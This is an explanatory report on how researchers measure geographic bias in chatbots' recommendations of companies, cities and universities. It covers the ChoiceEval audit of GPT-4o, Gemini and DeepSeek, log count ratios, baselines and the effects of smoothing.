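# Geographic bias in language models' recommendations of companies, cities and universities: how it is measured and what has been found

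## What geographic bias in a recommendation means

Geographic bias in a language model's recommendations is an imbalance in where the recommended companies, cities and universities come from. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. People ask these chatbots which laptop to buy, where to study and where to spend a weekend, and the answers name companies, universities and cities from some countries far more often than from others. Most of the research on this bias dates from 2024 or later. It borrows many ideas from older work on search engines and online shops, where the contents of a list also determine which sellers a customer sees.

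In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights. The model listed Delta Air Lines, Alaska Airlines, Hawaiian Airlines, Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways.

Each airline here is an *entity*, meaning a company, brand, city or university that a model can recommend. Each entity fills one of the list's five places, or *recommendation slots*. A *region* is the country or group of countries to which a researcher assigns an entity. If airlines are assigned by headquarters, the United States has three slots in this answer, Asia has two and Europe has none. The *user profile* is the person, invented or implied, for whom the model makes the recommendation. The airline question doesn't include this person's home city, budget or route.

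A model may default to a particular country even when the user's profile is blank. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the internal state of three open models (versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen) when a prompt about social norms named a country and when it named none. Naming the United States changed the internal state least in all three, so without a named country the models already behaved much as if the prompt had said "United States". The more a country's name changed the internal state, the more it improved the answers for that country. Recommendations may differ from social norms, but if the same default applies, models treat a question that mentions no location much as if an American had asked it.

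### The entity recommended and the user asking

Geographic bias can refer to which entities a model recommends or to how well it answers users in different places. A European airline might complain that it is recommended too rarely, while a traveller in Kenya might complain of getting a worse answer than a traveller in Canada. Research on recommender systems, the software that picks films or products for a customer, has long distinguished the two. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) credits Burke (2017) with the distinction between fairness to the producers of the recommended items and fairness to the consumers who receive them. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) illustrates the consumer side with job advertisements, where women might receive lower-quality results than other users. This report is about the producer side, that is, which companies,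 cities and universities get recommended.

An experiment can find one kind of bias without the other. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the origin of a person's name in one test and the institution in another, and recorded the scores that several models gave. Anglo, Latino and Arabic names received average scores of 7.54, 7.61 and 7.63, differences small enough to be due to chance. An institution's high prestige raised the score by about 0.19 points, and its location in a developed country raised it by about 0.13. Both effects were statistically significant.

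The two sides overlap because facts about the user can change which entities appear. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, put a country into a hidden user profile and gave five models prompts that had nothing to do with place. The share of Llama 3.1-8B's answers that referred to the user's country rose from 0.04% to as much as 31.7%. A study of entities therefore has to hold the user profile fixed or vary it on purpose.

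### Three standards for calling a list biased

Calling a list biased implies that a fair list would be different. Researchers use at least three standards of fairness, often without saying which.

Under the first standard, every region should get the same number of slots. Under the second, a region's slots should match its share of something in the world, such as sales, visitors or places in a ranking. Under the third, the list should fit the situation of the person asking, whatever regional mix results. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) describes three similar targets for a group's exposure in search results: parity between groups, proportion to the group's items in the whole collection, and proportion to its items that are relevant to the query. The last target is close to the third standard if the query contains enough information about the user.

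Suppose the ten universities a chatbot names are the top ten in the QS World University Rankings 2025. Rienecker and colleagues count five of them as European, four as American and one as Asian.

- By equal counts the list fails. Each of the three regions should have 3⅓ slots, so Europe and the United States have too many and Asia has fewer than a third of its due.
- By share of the QS top ten the list passes exactly.
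- For a student in Hanoi who cannot afford to live abroad the list fails completely, since none of the ten is in Vietnam. Ten Vietnamese universities would have served this student well and failed both of the other standards.

None of the three standards is obviously right. Equal counts need no outside data, but the result depends on how the researcher divides the map. Each region is due a third of the recommendations if there are three regions, but only a fifth if there are five. The standard also entitles a region with two airlines to as many recommendations as a region with two hundred. Shares avoid that problem, but the researcher has to choose which share to use. *Managing multi-facet bias in collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2023), a study of conventional recommenders, took each continent's share of the input data as its target, so any imbalance already in the data becomes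 part of the definition of fairness. A university ranking raises the same concern, since its criteria may suit some countries better than others.

Fit is probably closest to what the user wants. Someone in Stockholm who asks for a mobile operator needs one that sells service in Sweden, whatever its share of the world market. But fit is also the hardest to score, because the researcher has to know or invent the user's circumstances and then judge each entity against them.

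A single answer is too short to test against the first two standards. For example, five recommendations cannot be divided evenly among three regions. Researchers therefore add up each region's recommendations across many questions before comparing regions, and any claim of bias refers to those totals.

### Where the imbalance might come from

Researchers have proposed three main sources of geographic bias: the text a model learns from, the developer's later tuning, and the web pages that some chatbots fetch when a user asks a question. These explanations are hypotheses when applied to recommendations, because much of the evidence comes from other tasks and researchers cannot separate the three sources by recording only a chatbot's answers.

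**Training text.** Models learn mostly from the web, which is heavily weighted towards English and the United States. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites with a known language in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. Common Crawl, whose web archive is a common source of training text, acknowledges a lasting bias towards English in its data. For C4, a filtered version of that archive, *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the content and servers in India, the next country, 3.4%. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a text comes from, but the language used also suggests an American bias. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found more American than British usage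 in all six training corpora they examined. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of datasets on average.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of how unequal training text could lead to unequal answers. The researchers trained small models and tested them at many points during training with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text of OLMo-2, an open family of models, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Early in training, the small models tended to pick the name they had seen more often, which in this case is the wrong answer. Given enough worked examples of the task, they later learned to compare the actual areas, but they still did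 better when the right answer was also the more frequent name. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker when the researchers evened out how often each name appeared, which shows that frequency was one of its causes. They found the same order of phases in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They did not test questions such as "Which city should I visit?", where the preference might well last longer because there is no correct answer for training to teach.

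People write more about rich countries, so the effects of frequency and wealth are easy to confuse. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) tested models on questions about time and place and found no bias towards Western or high-income countries. Accuracy was higher for places whose names the models could predict easily, which suggests that the names were common in training. For brands, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that prominence in recommendations correlates with search interest, news coverage and online conversation. This is consistent with both the training-text hypothesis and the retrieval hypothesis.

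**Tuning by the developer.** After the first stage of training, a developer tunes the model on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. The people who write the examples and make the judgements could bring in a national point of view. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared open models before and after tuning on survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered. Tuning moved the models closer to opinion in the United States relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. The paper also found that a reward model, a program that scores answers during tuning, rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The language model tuned with those scores did not seem to pick up the preference, which is a good reason not to infer a chatbot's behaviour from its tuning materials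 alone. Tuning may even reduce bias. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 prompts that forced a choice between regions with no good reason to choose. Its bias score ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 down to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper suggests that tuning may account for some of the drop, but this is a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the pages they find may favour some countries. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, sent queries about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries to three search engines and four language models with web search. For local users, 41.3% of the news from the search engines was domestic, and the share from the language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. That study covers news rather than recommendations.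 Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, examined 131,514 citations from answers about 66 brands. Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of the 12 query languages, though it supplied only about 4% of all citations. Citations don't fully show which pages shaped an answer, because a system can fetch pages that it never cites, or write the answer first and add the links afterwards.

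### How the research began

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), which tested ratings rather than recommendations. It asked five models of the time to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, its address, a list of nearby places and a topic. On topics with a known answer, such as population density or average temperature, the models' ratings put places in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of up to 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

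Manvi and colleagues then used the same prompts to ask how likeable, attractive, moral, intelligent and hard-working the residents were. They held that an unbiased model should rate every place alike, rate at random or refuse, which in effect applies the equal-counts standard to ratings. The models instead tended to give low ratings to much of Africa and to parts of the Middle East and South Asia. The ratings had a correlation of up to 0.70 with infant survival, a stand-in for living conditions.

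To compare models, the researchers multiplied three quantities:

*bias score = ρ × MAD × a²*

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *a* is the share of prompts the model answered. A model scores zero if it gives every place the same rating or always refuses to answer. Averaged over the five topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54, Mixtral 8x7B 0.32, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.19, GPT-4 Turbo 0.10 and Llama 2 70B 0.09. All five models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly as early evidence that models of the same generation can differ about sixfold.

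When a model recommends five cities, it has to leave out the rest, so even a very slight preference may decide which cities appear at all. Ratings don't have this limit, because a model can give every city a 7.

### Kinds of study

Studies of recommendations differ mainly in how much the researcher controls. In the least controlled studies, researchers ask a model open questions, such as which airline it recommends, and count the names in its answers by region. These studies come closest to what a user sees. They can show that an imbalance exists and how large it is, but they reveal little about its cause. Whether the imbalance counts as bias depends on the standard used to judge it.

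Simulated users give researchers some control over who the recommendations are for. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked for university recommendations on behalf of invented students, which lets a researcher see whether the recommendations change with the student. Audits that compare a model's answers with a full listing of businesses can count the businesses it left out. Open questions alone don't allow this count, because the answers record only what the model named.

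The most controlled tests change one thing and keep the rest the same. A researcher might swap the name of a company or country in an otherwise identical description, force a choice between two options, or add news that the model may have lacked. A difference in the answers then has a known cause, but few real users would write such prompts. Researchers can vary the language of the question or the user's location in the same way, to find out whether an imbalance measured in English holds for someone who asks in Portuguese from Brazil.

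## Brands, cities and universities named by three chatbots

Rienecker and colleagues ran one of the larger studies of chatbots' answers to open questions. In March 2025 they put 2,070 questions on ten topics to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked the questions in English from Sweden, and opened a new chat for each one so that no earlier conversation could affect the answer. They published the results in March 2026 and called their method ChoiceEval. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

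### How ChoiceEval works

Six of the ten topics are products and services: electric cars, hotel chains, laptops, running shoes, smartphones and telephone providers. The other four are universities, weekend getaway cities, travel destinations and wine regions. An earlier version of the audit, *Are They Playing Favourites?* by Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, covered these ten topics and ten more, including airlines and social media.

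The researchers wanted questions that customers might really ask, so they began with nine types of consumer adapted from market research:

- performance and quality
- budget-conscious
- innovation and technology
- health and wellness
- ethical and environmental
- convenience
- experience and lifestyle
- novice or expert
- cultural and social influences

GPT-4o adapted each consumer type to each topic and then wrote 23 questions for each combination. For universities, "health and wellness" became "student wellness and health services", and one of the questions was which universities have initiatives for stress management. The nine types gave 207 questions per topic. Only the subject of a question indicated to the chatbots which type of consumer was supposed to be asking.

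The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract five names from each chatbot answer, which could run to several paragraphs. They instructed it to act as five independent experts, each listing the top five recommendations in the answer. The five entities listed by the most experts became the answer's five recommendations, and the experts' ordering broke ties. For example, GPT-4o extracted Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford from an answer about universities with research parks.

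Five votes from one model are less reliable than five votes from five people, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it rereads the same text, so the human checks matter more. The researchers read every question for correctness, and a reviewer merged duplicate names such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". A human evaluator also checked a random sample of fifteen questions per topic, about 7% of the total, and agreed with the extracted names every time. Extraction errors are therefore unlikely to explain large regional differences.

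These checks are less informative about the questions themselves. GPT-4o, one of the three chatbots tested, wrote them. If it tends to write as if for an American customer, its questions may use American terms or reflect American concerns, and all three chatbots would then have answered questions with a slight American slant. The researchers don't report checking for this.

### Each model's favourite

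For each model and topic, Rienecker and colleagues identified the entity that appeared in the most answers, in any of the five slots. Averaged over the ten topics, the most frequent entity appeared in 75.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 71.2% of Gemini's and 70.3% of DeepSeek's.

All three models named Tesla most often among electric car makers, in 92.2% of GPT-4o's answers, 90.7% of Gemini's and 88.9% of DeepSeek's. They also all named Samsung most often for smartphones (91% to 100%), Marriott for hotels (42.5% to 77.2%) and Stanford for universities. Stanford appeared in 84.6% of Gemini's answers, although one of the nine sets of questions was for budget-conscious students. GPT-4o and DeepSeek named Nike most often for running shoes and Dell for laptops, while Gemini named Brooks and Lenovo.

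A model can recommend cities almost entirely from one country even when no single city appears in most of its answers. Gemini's most frequent weekend city was Asheville, North Carolina, which appeared in only 30.6% of its answers, but its ten most frequent cities were all American. GPT-4o named Portland most often (28.0%), and its top ten held nine American cities and Barcelona. DeepSeek named Paris most often (51.2%). All three models named the United States most often as a country to visit, though in fewer than half of their answers. For wine, GPT-4o named the United States most often (86.1%), while Gemini and DeepSeek named France in 90.4% and 100% of answers.

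Gemini gave a direct recommendation 73% of the time, against 97.5% for GPT-4o. The favourite's rate is a share of all 207 answers, including those with no recommendation, so Gemini's favourites look weaker than they were in the answers that did recommend something. This could also distort the regional comparison if Gemini's answers without a recommendation were mainly to certain kinds of question. The researchers give no breakdown by topic.

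For laptops, each model favoured much the same brands from run to run. The researchers ran the laptop questions five times and ranked the brands by frequency each time, and the rank correlation between any two runs was at least 0.952 for every model. In the earlier version, Rienecker and colleagues did the same for questions about which country to live in, where the lowest correlation was 0.744, for DeepSeek. These figures describe totals over 207 questions, so a user who asks one question twice may still get two different lists.

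### American slots against European and Asian ones

The regional comparison covers eight topics and leaves out travel destinations and wine, where the answers are countries. The researchers assigned each entity to a region by its headquarters and dropped any entity that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Nearly all the remaining entities were from the United States, Europe or Asia. Four were from Canada, three were from Australasia, and none were from Africa or South America.

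The table shows the number of American slots for each European or Asian slot, so 1 means an even split. Rienecker and colleagues publish these results as logarithms averaged over the nine consumer types, and the ratios in the table are calculated from those averages.

| Topic | GPT-4o, US per Europe | Gemini, US per Europe | DeepSeek, US per Europe | GPT-4o, US per Asia | Gemini, US per Asia | DeepSeek, US per Asia |
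|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Laptops | 143 | 80 | 56 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Running shoes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| Smartphones | 18.0 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Telephone providers | 3.8 | 21 | 4.8 | 140 | 36 | 23 |
| Universities | 8.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 143 | 42 | 140 |
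| Weekend cities | 5.5 | 47 | 0.37 | 15 | 47 | 1.4 |

The largest ratios are the least exact. A ratio of 143 means that the other region received almost no slots, so the ratio depends mostly on the small constant that the researchers add to every count to avoid dividing by zero. Gemini's ratio for weekend cities is 47 against both Europe and Asia because both regions had a count of zero.

Most of the ratios are well above 1. For GPT-4o, the American lead over Europe is statistically significant in all eight topics, and the lead over Asia is significant in seven. Smartphones are the clearest exception. Gemini and DeepSeek divided their slots almost evenly between American and Asian makers, and GPT-4o gave Asian makers about 1.4 slots for every American one. Gemini also split its laptop slots about evenly between American and Asian makers. Europe led the United States only in DeepSeek's weekend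 cities, with 2.7 European slots for every American one.

In Rienecker and colleagues' tables, the ratios for Gemini and GPT-4o approach or exceed 7:1 in 18 of 32 comparisons (two models, eight topics and two pairs of regions), although they write that this is true "in all our comparisons". The ratio is 7 or more in 17 comparisons, 6.8 in one, and 5.5 or less in the other 14. The statement does hold for averages over the eight topics, which run from 8.2 to 12.6. It is probably left over from the earlier version, in which they pooled eleven topics and got ratios between 6.96 and 11.5 for the two American models.

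The results also depend heavily on which regions the United States is compared with. In the earlier version, the researchers also compared it with all other regions combined. Gemini then gave 3.2 American slots for every non-American slot, and GPT-4o gave 2.6. DeepSeek gave 1.5, which is not significantly different from an even split. For electric cars, all three models were close to even, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.3. American car makers got more slots than Europe's or Asia's separately, but only about half of all the slots.

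The 2026 tables omit three of the eleven topics in that version, which removes evidence both for and against a bias towards the United States. For airlines, the United States had no significant lead over Europe or Asia, and DeepSeek significantly favoured non-American airlines when the researchers combined all other regions. Answers about dating platforms and social media leaned heavily towards the United States, which the researchers attributed partly to the real dominance of American firms.

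DeepSeek's recommendations were more balanced on average, but this varied by topic. Across electric cars, laptops, running shoes and smartphones, the average ratio of American to Asian slots was 2.4 for DeepSeek, 2.4 for Gemini and 2.3 for GPT-4o, so the Chinese model did not give Asian manufacturers a larger share relative to American ones than the American models did. DeepSeek also favored American over European universities more strongly than the other two did. The United States' lead over Asia was smaller in DeepSeek's recommendations than in GPT-4o's, mostly because of weekend cities and telephone providers.

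### Questions that depend on where the user is

Telephone providers and weekend cities are also the two topics where a good answer depends most on where the user lives. Gemini and DeepSeek named Verizon most often as a provider (88.0% and 85.5% of answers), while GPT-4o named T-Mobile most often (93.2%). These suggestions are sensible for a user in Chicago but not for one in Stockholm.

An American answer to such a question has at least two explanations. The model may favour American companies, or it may have treated the user as American and answered well on that basis. The second is plausible because the questions were in English and named no country. More native English speakers live in the United States than anywhere else, so that assumption is often correct. Counting slots can't separate the two explanations, since both produce American names.

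The researchers reply that they controlled for location by using a Swedish internet address. This rules out the possibility that the chatbots adapted to an American address, but it doesn't show that the models had the user's location. A chatbot can use an address only if its developer passes the location to the model, and the researchers don't establish that any of the three developers did. Recommending Verizon was a clear error if the models were given the location, but otherwise the Swedish address had no effect and the only clue was the English text. Adding "I live in Sweden" to the same questions would have been a better test.

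Without these two topics, the average number of American slots per Asian slot falls from 9.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o and from 8.5 to 5.0 for Gemini. DeepSeek's stays at 5.5, so all three models end up at about the same level. Against Europe, Gemini's average falls from 12.6 to 9.3, but GPT-4o's rises from 8.2 to 9.9 because laptops and smartphones then weigh more heavily. The objection therefore explains a good part of the lead over Asia and most of the apparent difference there between the American and Chinese models, but a large American lead remains unexplained.

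Some of what remains may also depend on location. Many students can't afford to study abroad, and some car makers don't sell in every country. Running shoes are a better test because the big brands sell almost everywhere. GPT-4o still gave American shoe brands 4.4 slots for every one it gave European brands.

*The Culture Within* found an American default in three open models, which supports the idea that the chatbots assumed an American user. The three models also matched the social norms of English-speaking countries better than those of other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points when they wrote freely and by no more than 11.2 points when they chose from a list of options. Telling the models about a relevant cultural value hardly narrowed the gap in free writing, but adding the country's name cut it to between 5.8 and 7.3 points. ChoiceEval's questions call for free writing and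 name no country, the conditions under which this default was strongest.

Other researchers have begun to treat defaulting to American answers as a fault in its own right. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on questions whose correct answer differs between countries, without naming a country, and records whether the reply gives the American answer. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for answers to people seeking information, has a similar test. An answer fails if it presents American institutions or rules as the default when nothing in the question points to the United States, but it can pass if it clearly warns the user that the information is American. ChoiceEval ignores such warnings because its extraction step keeps only the names. "Verizon, if you are in the United States" and plain "Verizon" each count as one American slot.

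*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends that a chatbot ask for the user's location when the answer depends on local rules, rather than infer the country from the language of the question. The same advice would suit questions about mobile operators, although frequent clarifying questions make a chatbot tiresome to use. Some of the answers in which Gemini gave no direct recommendation may have been requests for the user's location, which for a telephone provider would have been better than naming Verizon.

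### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated ChoiceEval's regional counts on models released in 2026. The closest study is *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), which tested the brand choices of 102 models between 30 September and 10 October 2026. It covered 42 categories, six of which match ChoiceEval's. Parikh asked the models to name or recommend a brand and reply with only its name. In a separate two-step test, Parikh asked for a recommendation in the ordinary way, then asked which brand the model would pick.

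| Category | Favourites in 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek) | Most often named, 2026 | Most often recommended, 2026 | Most often picked, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | Tesla, Tesla, Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Hyundai |
| Hotel | Marriott, Marriott, Marriott | Marriott | Marriott | Hyatt |
| Laptop | Dell, Lenovo, Dell | Dell | Lenovo | Apple |
| Mobile carrier | T-Mobile, Verizon, Verizon | Verizon | T-Mobile | T-Mobile |
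| Running shoe | Nike, Brooks, Nike | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Smartphone | Samsung, Samsung, Samsung | Samsung | Samsung | Google Pixel |

In all six categories, the brand that the 2026 models recommended most often had also been the top recommendation of at least one of the three older models. These top recommendations have therefore lasted through more than a year of new releases. This is weaker evidence about regions, because Parikh recorded one name per answer and didn't count the other names' countries.

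The wording of the question changed the top brand, and sometimes its country. When models were asked to "pick" a brand instead of "name" one, a Korean car maker replaced an American one, and an American phone maker replaced a Korean one. In airlines, a category that ChoiceEval's 2026 tables leave out, Singapore Airlines replaced Delta. In the two-step test, the brand that a model named by default still appeared in its list of recommendations 83% of the time, but the model picked it only 31% of the time. ChoiceEval gives every place in the top five equal weight, so it would not detect most of this shift. A user who asks for one choice may see a different regional balance from one who asks for a list.

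Parikh traced the shift to a stage of tuning in which a model learns which of two answers is better. In three families of open models, this stage raised the probability of the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the tuning examples hardly mentioned brands. A developer could therefore unintentionally change which countries' brands its chatbot recommends.

The newer models still tend to answer as if the user were American. Parikh's questions named no country, and the models recommended Chase most often when asked about banks. When asked to pick one, they most often chose Ally Bank, an online bank that serves US customers.

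## Measuring favouritism with log ratios and baselines

GPT-4o named American running-shoe brands 4.4 times as often as European ones, but this may not all be favouritism. A neutral recommender might also have named more American brands, since the United States has some very large shoe companies. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's counts with a baseline set of counts, and using log ratios turns that comparison into a subtraction.

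### From counts to log ratios

*Odds* compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If 80 of 100 slots go to American brands and 20 to European ones, the odds that a slot is American are 80 to 20, or 4. Odds of 1 mean an even split.

Equal leads in opposite directions should cancel out when averaged, but odds don't. A four-to-one lead for the United States is 4 and the same lead for Europe is 0.25, which average to about 2.1. Taking natural logarithms first fixes this. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which *e* (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number. Since ln 4 is 1.39 and ln 0.25 is −1.39, their average is 0, the logarithm of an even split. Raising *e* to the power of a logarithm turns it back into a ratio.

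For each model, topic and consumer type, Rienecker and colleagues counted the slots won by region A and region B and calculated

*log count ratio = ln((n<sub>A</sub> + 0.5) / (n<sub>B</sub> + 0.5))*

The 0.5, called the *smoothing constant*, prevents division by zero. Some of the published averages over the nine consumer types convert as follows.

| Model and topic | Regions compared | Published average | As a ratio |
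|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, running shoes | US and Europe | 1.48 | 4.4 American slots per European slot |
| GPT-4o, weekend cities | US and Europe | 1.71 | 5.5 American slots per European slot |
| DeepSeek, weekend cities | US and Europe | −1.00 | 2.7 European slots per American slot |
| GPT-4o, smartphones | US and Asia | −0.362 | 1.4 Asian slots per American slot |
| Gemini, laptops | US and Asia | 0.0848 | 1.1 American slots per Asian slot |
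| GPT-4o, laptops | US and Europe | 4.96 | 143 American slots per European slot |

Averaging logarithms gives a typical ratio, which can differ from the ratio of the totals. If one consumer type has a ratio of 2:1 and another has 8:1, the average logarithm converts to 4:1, while the ordinary average is 5:1. Conversions are also easy to get wrong. In the earlier version of their audit, Rienecker and colleagues give DeepSeek's pooled American lead over Europe as a logarithm of 1.39 and a ratio of 5.53, but *e* to the power 1.39 is 4.0, so one number must be wrong.

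They call their measure a log odds ratio, which is slightly misleading. Dividing the American count by the European count gives the odds that a slot is American, among slots that went to either the United States or Europe. An odds *ratio* divides one set of odds by another, so it needs a second pair of counts. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) uses the term in this stricter sense to compare the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. In speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, a Republican's odds of using "baby" or a related word were 5.4 times a Democrat's.

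For recommendations, the second pair can come from a baseline or from another model.

### Subtracting a baseline

Rienecker and colleagues report that four of the ten largest shoe companies are American, three are European and three are Asian. Suppose a neutral recommender would give each of those ten companies the same number of slots. The American lead over Europe would then be 4 to 3, and ln(4/3) is 0.29. Subtracting this from GPT-4o's figure gives

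*1.48 − 0.29 = 1.19*

which converts to 3.3:1. GPT-4o's ratio of American to European slots was 3.3 times what this baseline implies. The baseline explains part of the original 4.4:1, but most of the lead remains.

Subtracting a baseline can also increase the measured imbalance. The QS top ten has four American universities and five European ones, so its log count ratio is −0.22. Subtracting this raises GPT-4o's figure for universities from 2.15 (8.6:1) to 2.37 (10.7:1).

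Leaving out the baseline has the same effect as setting it to zero. A score of zero means that both regions received the same number of slots, so anyone who treats an unadjusted score as bias has adopted the equal-counts standard.

The result for shoes depends on how the baseline is built. Counting companies gives the largest the same weight as the tenth-largest. If American companies together sold three times as many running shoes as European ones, a sales baseline would be ln 3, or 1.10, and the American companies' remaining lead in GPT-4o's recommendations would be only about 1.5:1. Market data would refute the finding if they showed American companies selling 4.4 times as many, because the lead would then disappear.

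### Comparing two models

For weekend cities, GPT-4o scored 1.71 for the United States over Europe and DeepSeek scored −1.00. The difference is

*1.71 − (−1.00) = 2.71*

which converts to 15:1. GPT-4o's ratio of American to European cities was fifteen times DeepSeek's.

This comparison does not require knowing the baseline, which is the score a neutral recommender would get. Both models answered the same questions, so the baseline is the same for both. If it is *b*, GPT-4o's adjusted score is 1.71 − *b* and DeepSeek's is −1.00 − *b*, and subtracting the second from the first cancels *b*.

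However, the difference between the models doesn't show which one is biased. If the right ratio were 5.5 American cities per European city, GPT-4o would be neutral and DeepSeek would favour Europe. If the right ratio were one to one, GPT-4o would favour America and DeepSeek would favour Europe. Still, the gap is large enough to show, without any data on tourism, that the models can't both be close to neutral.

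### How smoothing sets the extreme values

Each consumer type has 23 questions with five slots each, for a maximum of 115 slots. If 71 of them go to American companies, the effect of the smoothing constant depends almost entirely on whether the other region has any slots.

| Smoothing constant | 71 American, 16 European | 71 American, 0 European |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.49 (4.4:1) | 6.57 (711:1) |
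| 0.5 | 1.47 (4.3:1) | 4.96 (143:1) |
| 1 | 1.44 (4.2:1) | 4.28 (72:1) |

With 16 European slots the constant hardly matters. With none, the same answers give 72:1 or 711:1, and a researcher could defend either.

The value 4.96 appears twice in the tables of Rienecker and colleagues, both for GPT-4o, once for laptops against Europe and once for universities against Asia. They don't publish the counts, so it has to be inferred that these results come from zeros. The evidence for this is strong for laptops. When Rienecker and colleagues combined all other regions in the earlier version, GPT-4o's laptop score was 0.749, with a p-value of 0.00159, and both numbers are identical to those for Asia alone. Even one European slot would have lowered the combined score slightly, so Europe almost certainly had none.

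The evidence is weaker for universities. GPT-4o scored 2.15 against Europe and 1.97 against all other regions combined, so some slots went to universities outside both the United States and Europe. They may all have been in Canada or Australasia, so that Asia got none, but the only evidence for this is the size of the 4.96 score.

When region B has no slots, the formula with a constant of 0.5 reduces to 2*n* + 1, where *n* is the number of slots region A received. The score then depends only on the number of American slots. Gemini's laptop score against Europe was 4.38, or 80:1, and the same check suggests that Gemini also gave Europe nothing. GPT-4o's 143:1 therefore looks like a much stronger bias than Gemini's 80:1, although both models excluded European laptops completely. The ratios differ because GPT-4o gave American laptops about 71 slots per consumer type and Gemini gave them about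 40. Part of that gap may exist because Gemini recommended nothing in a quarter of its answers.

Zeros also make it unreliable to subtract one model's score from another's, because the subtraction cancels the unknown baseline but not the smoothing constant. GPT-4o's laptop score minus Gemini's is 0.58, or 1.8:1, but that figure depends on the constant and may not reflect how the two models treat Europe. In these cases, raw counts such as "71 slots to none" describe the result better than any ratio.

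### Do the external benchmarks fit?

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) draw a distinction similar to that between shares and equal counts. A model's bias can be measured against the real world, where each country has its own neutral point, or against an ideal world, where everyone shares the same one. Research on race and gender usually uses the ideal baseline because people are owed equal treatment. Choi and colleagues prefer the real-world baseline for countries because countries behave differently from one another. Their reasoning seems to apply to shoe companies as well.

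Comparing a model's answers with the real world requires a record of what happened. In one test, Choi and colleagues asked four models to vote as a permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and compared the answers with the actual votes. A model scored +1 for a country if it predicted support where the country had voted against, −1 for the opposite error, and half a point when the error involved an abstention. In another test, they asked which of two countries was more "uncooperative". There is no official record of this, so they built a "pseudo" baseline from the countries' voting behaviour. Across the five tests, the models tended to overstate opposition from China and Russia and support from Britain, France and the United States.

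Like the question about uncooperative countries, questions about the best running shoe have no recorded answer. Sales figures and rankings are substitutes, and some are better than others. Rienecker and colleagues checked five of their eight topics against outside data, but only three of those checks include regional counts.

| Topic | Benchmark | US, Europe, Asia | GPT-4o, US per Europe | After subtracting the baseline |
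|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Ten largest footwear companies | 4, 3, 3 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Universities | QS top ten | 4, 5, 1 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Weekend cities | Ten cities most visited by international travellers | 0, 2, 8 | 5.5 | Undefined, or 28 with a constant of 0.5 |

Of the baselines, the QS ranking fits its topic best. It came out in June 2024, before the models answered, and it ranks universities, the same entities the models recommend. But it suits a question about the best research university much better than a question from a student on a tight budget. The regional split among ten universities may also differ from the split among the top fifty.

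The footwear benchmark is looser. The researchers describe it as the top ten brands by sales volume, but the list they cite ranks companies by revenue, which includes sales of sandals, football boots and, for some companies, a lot of clothing. A company that makes excellent running shoes and little else could easily be missing from the list.

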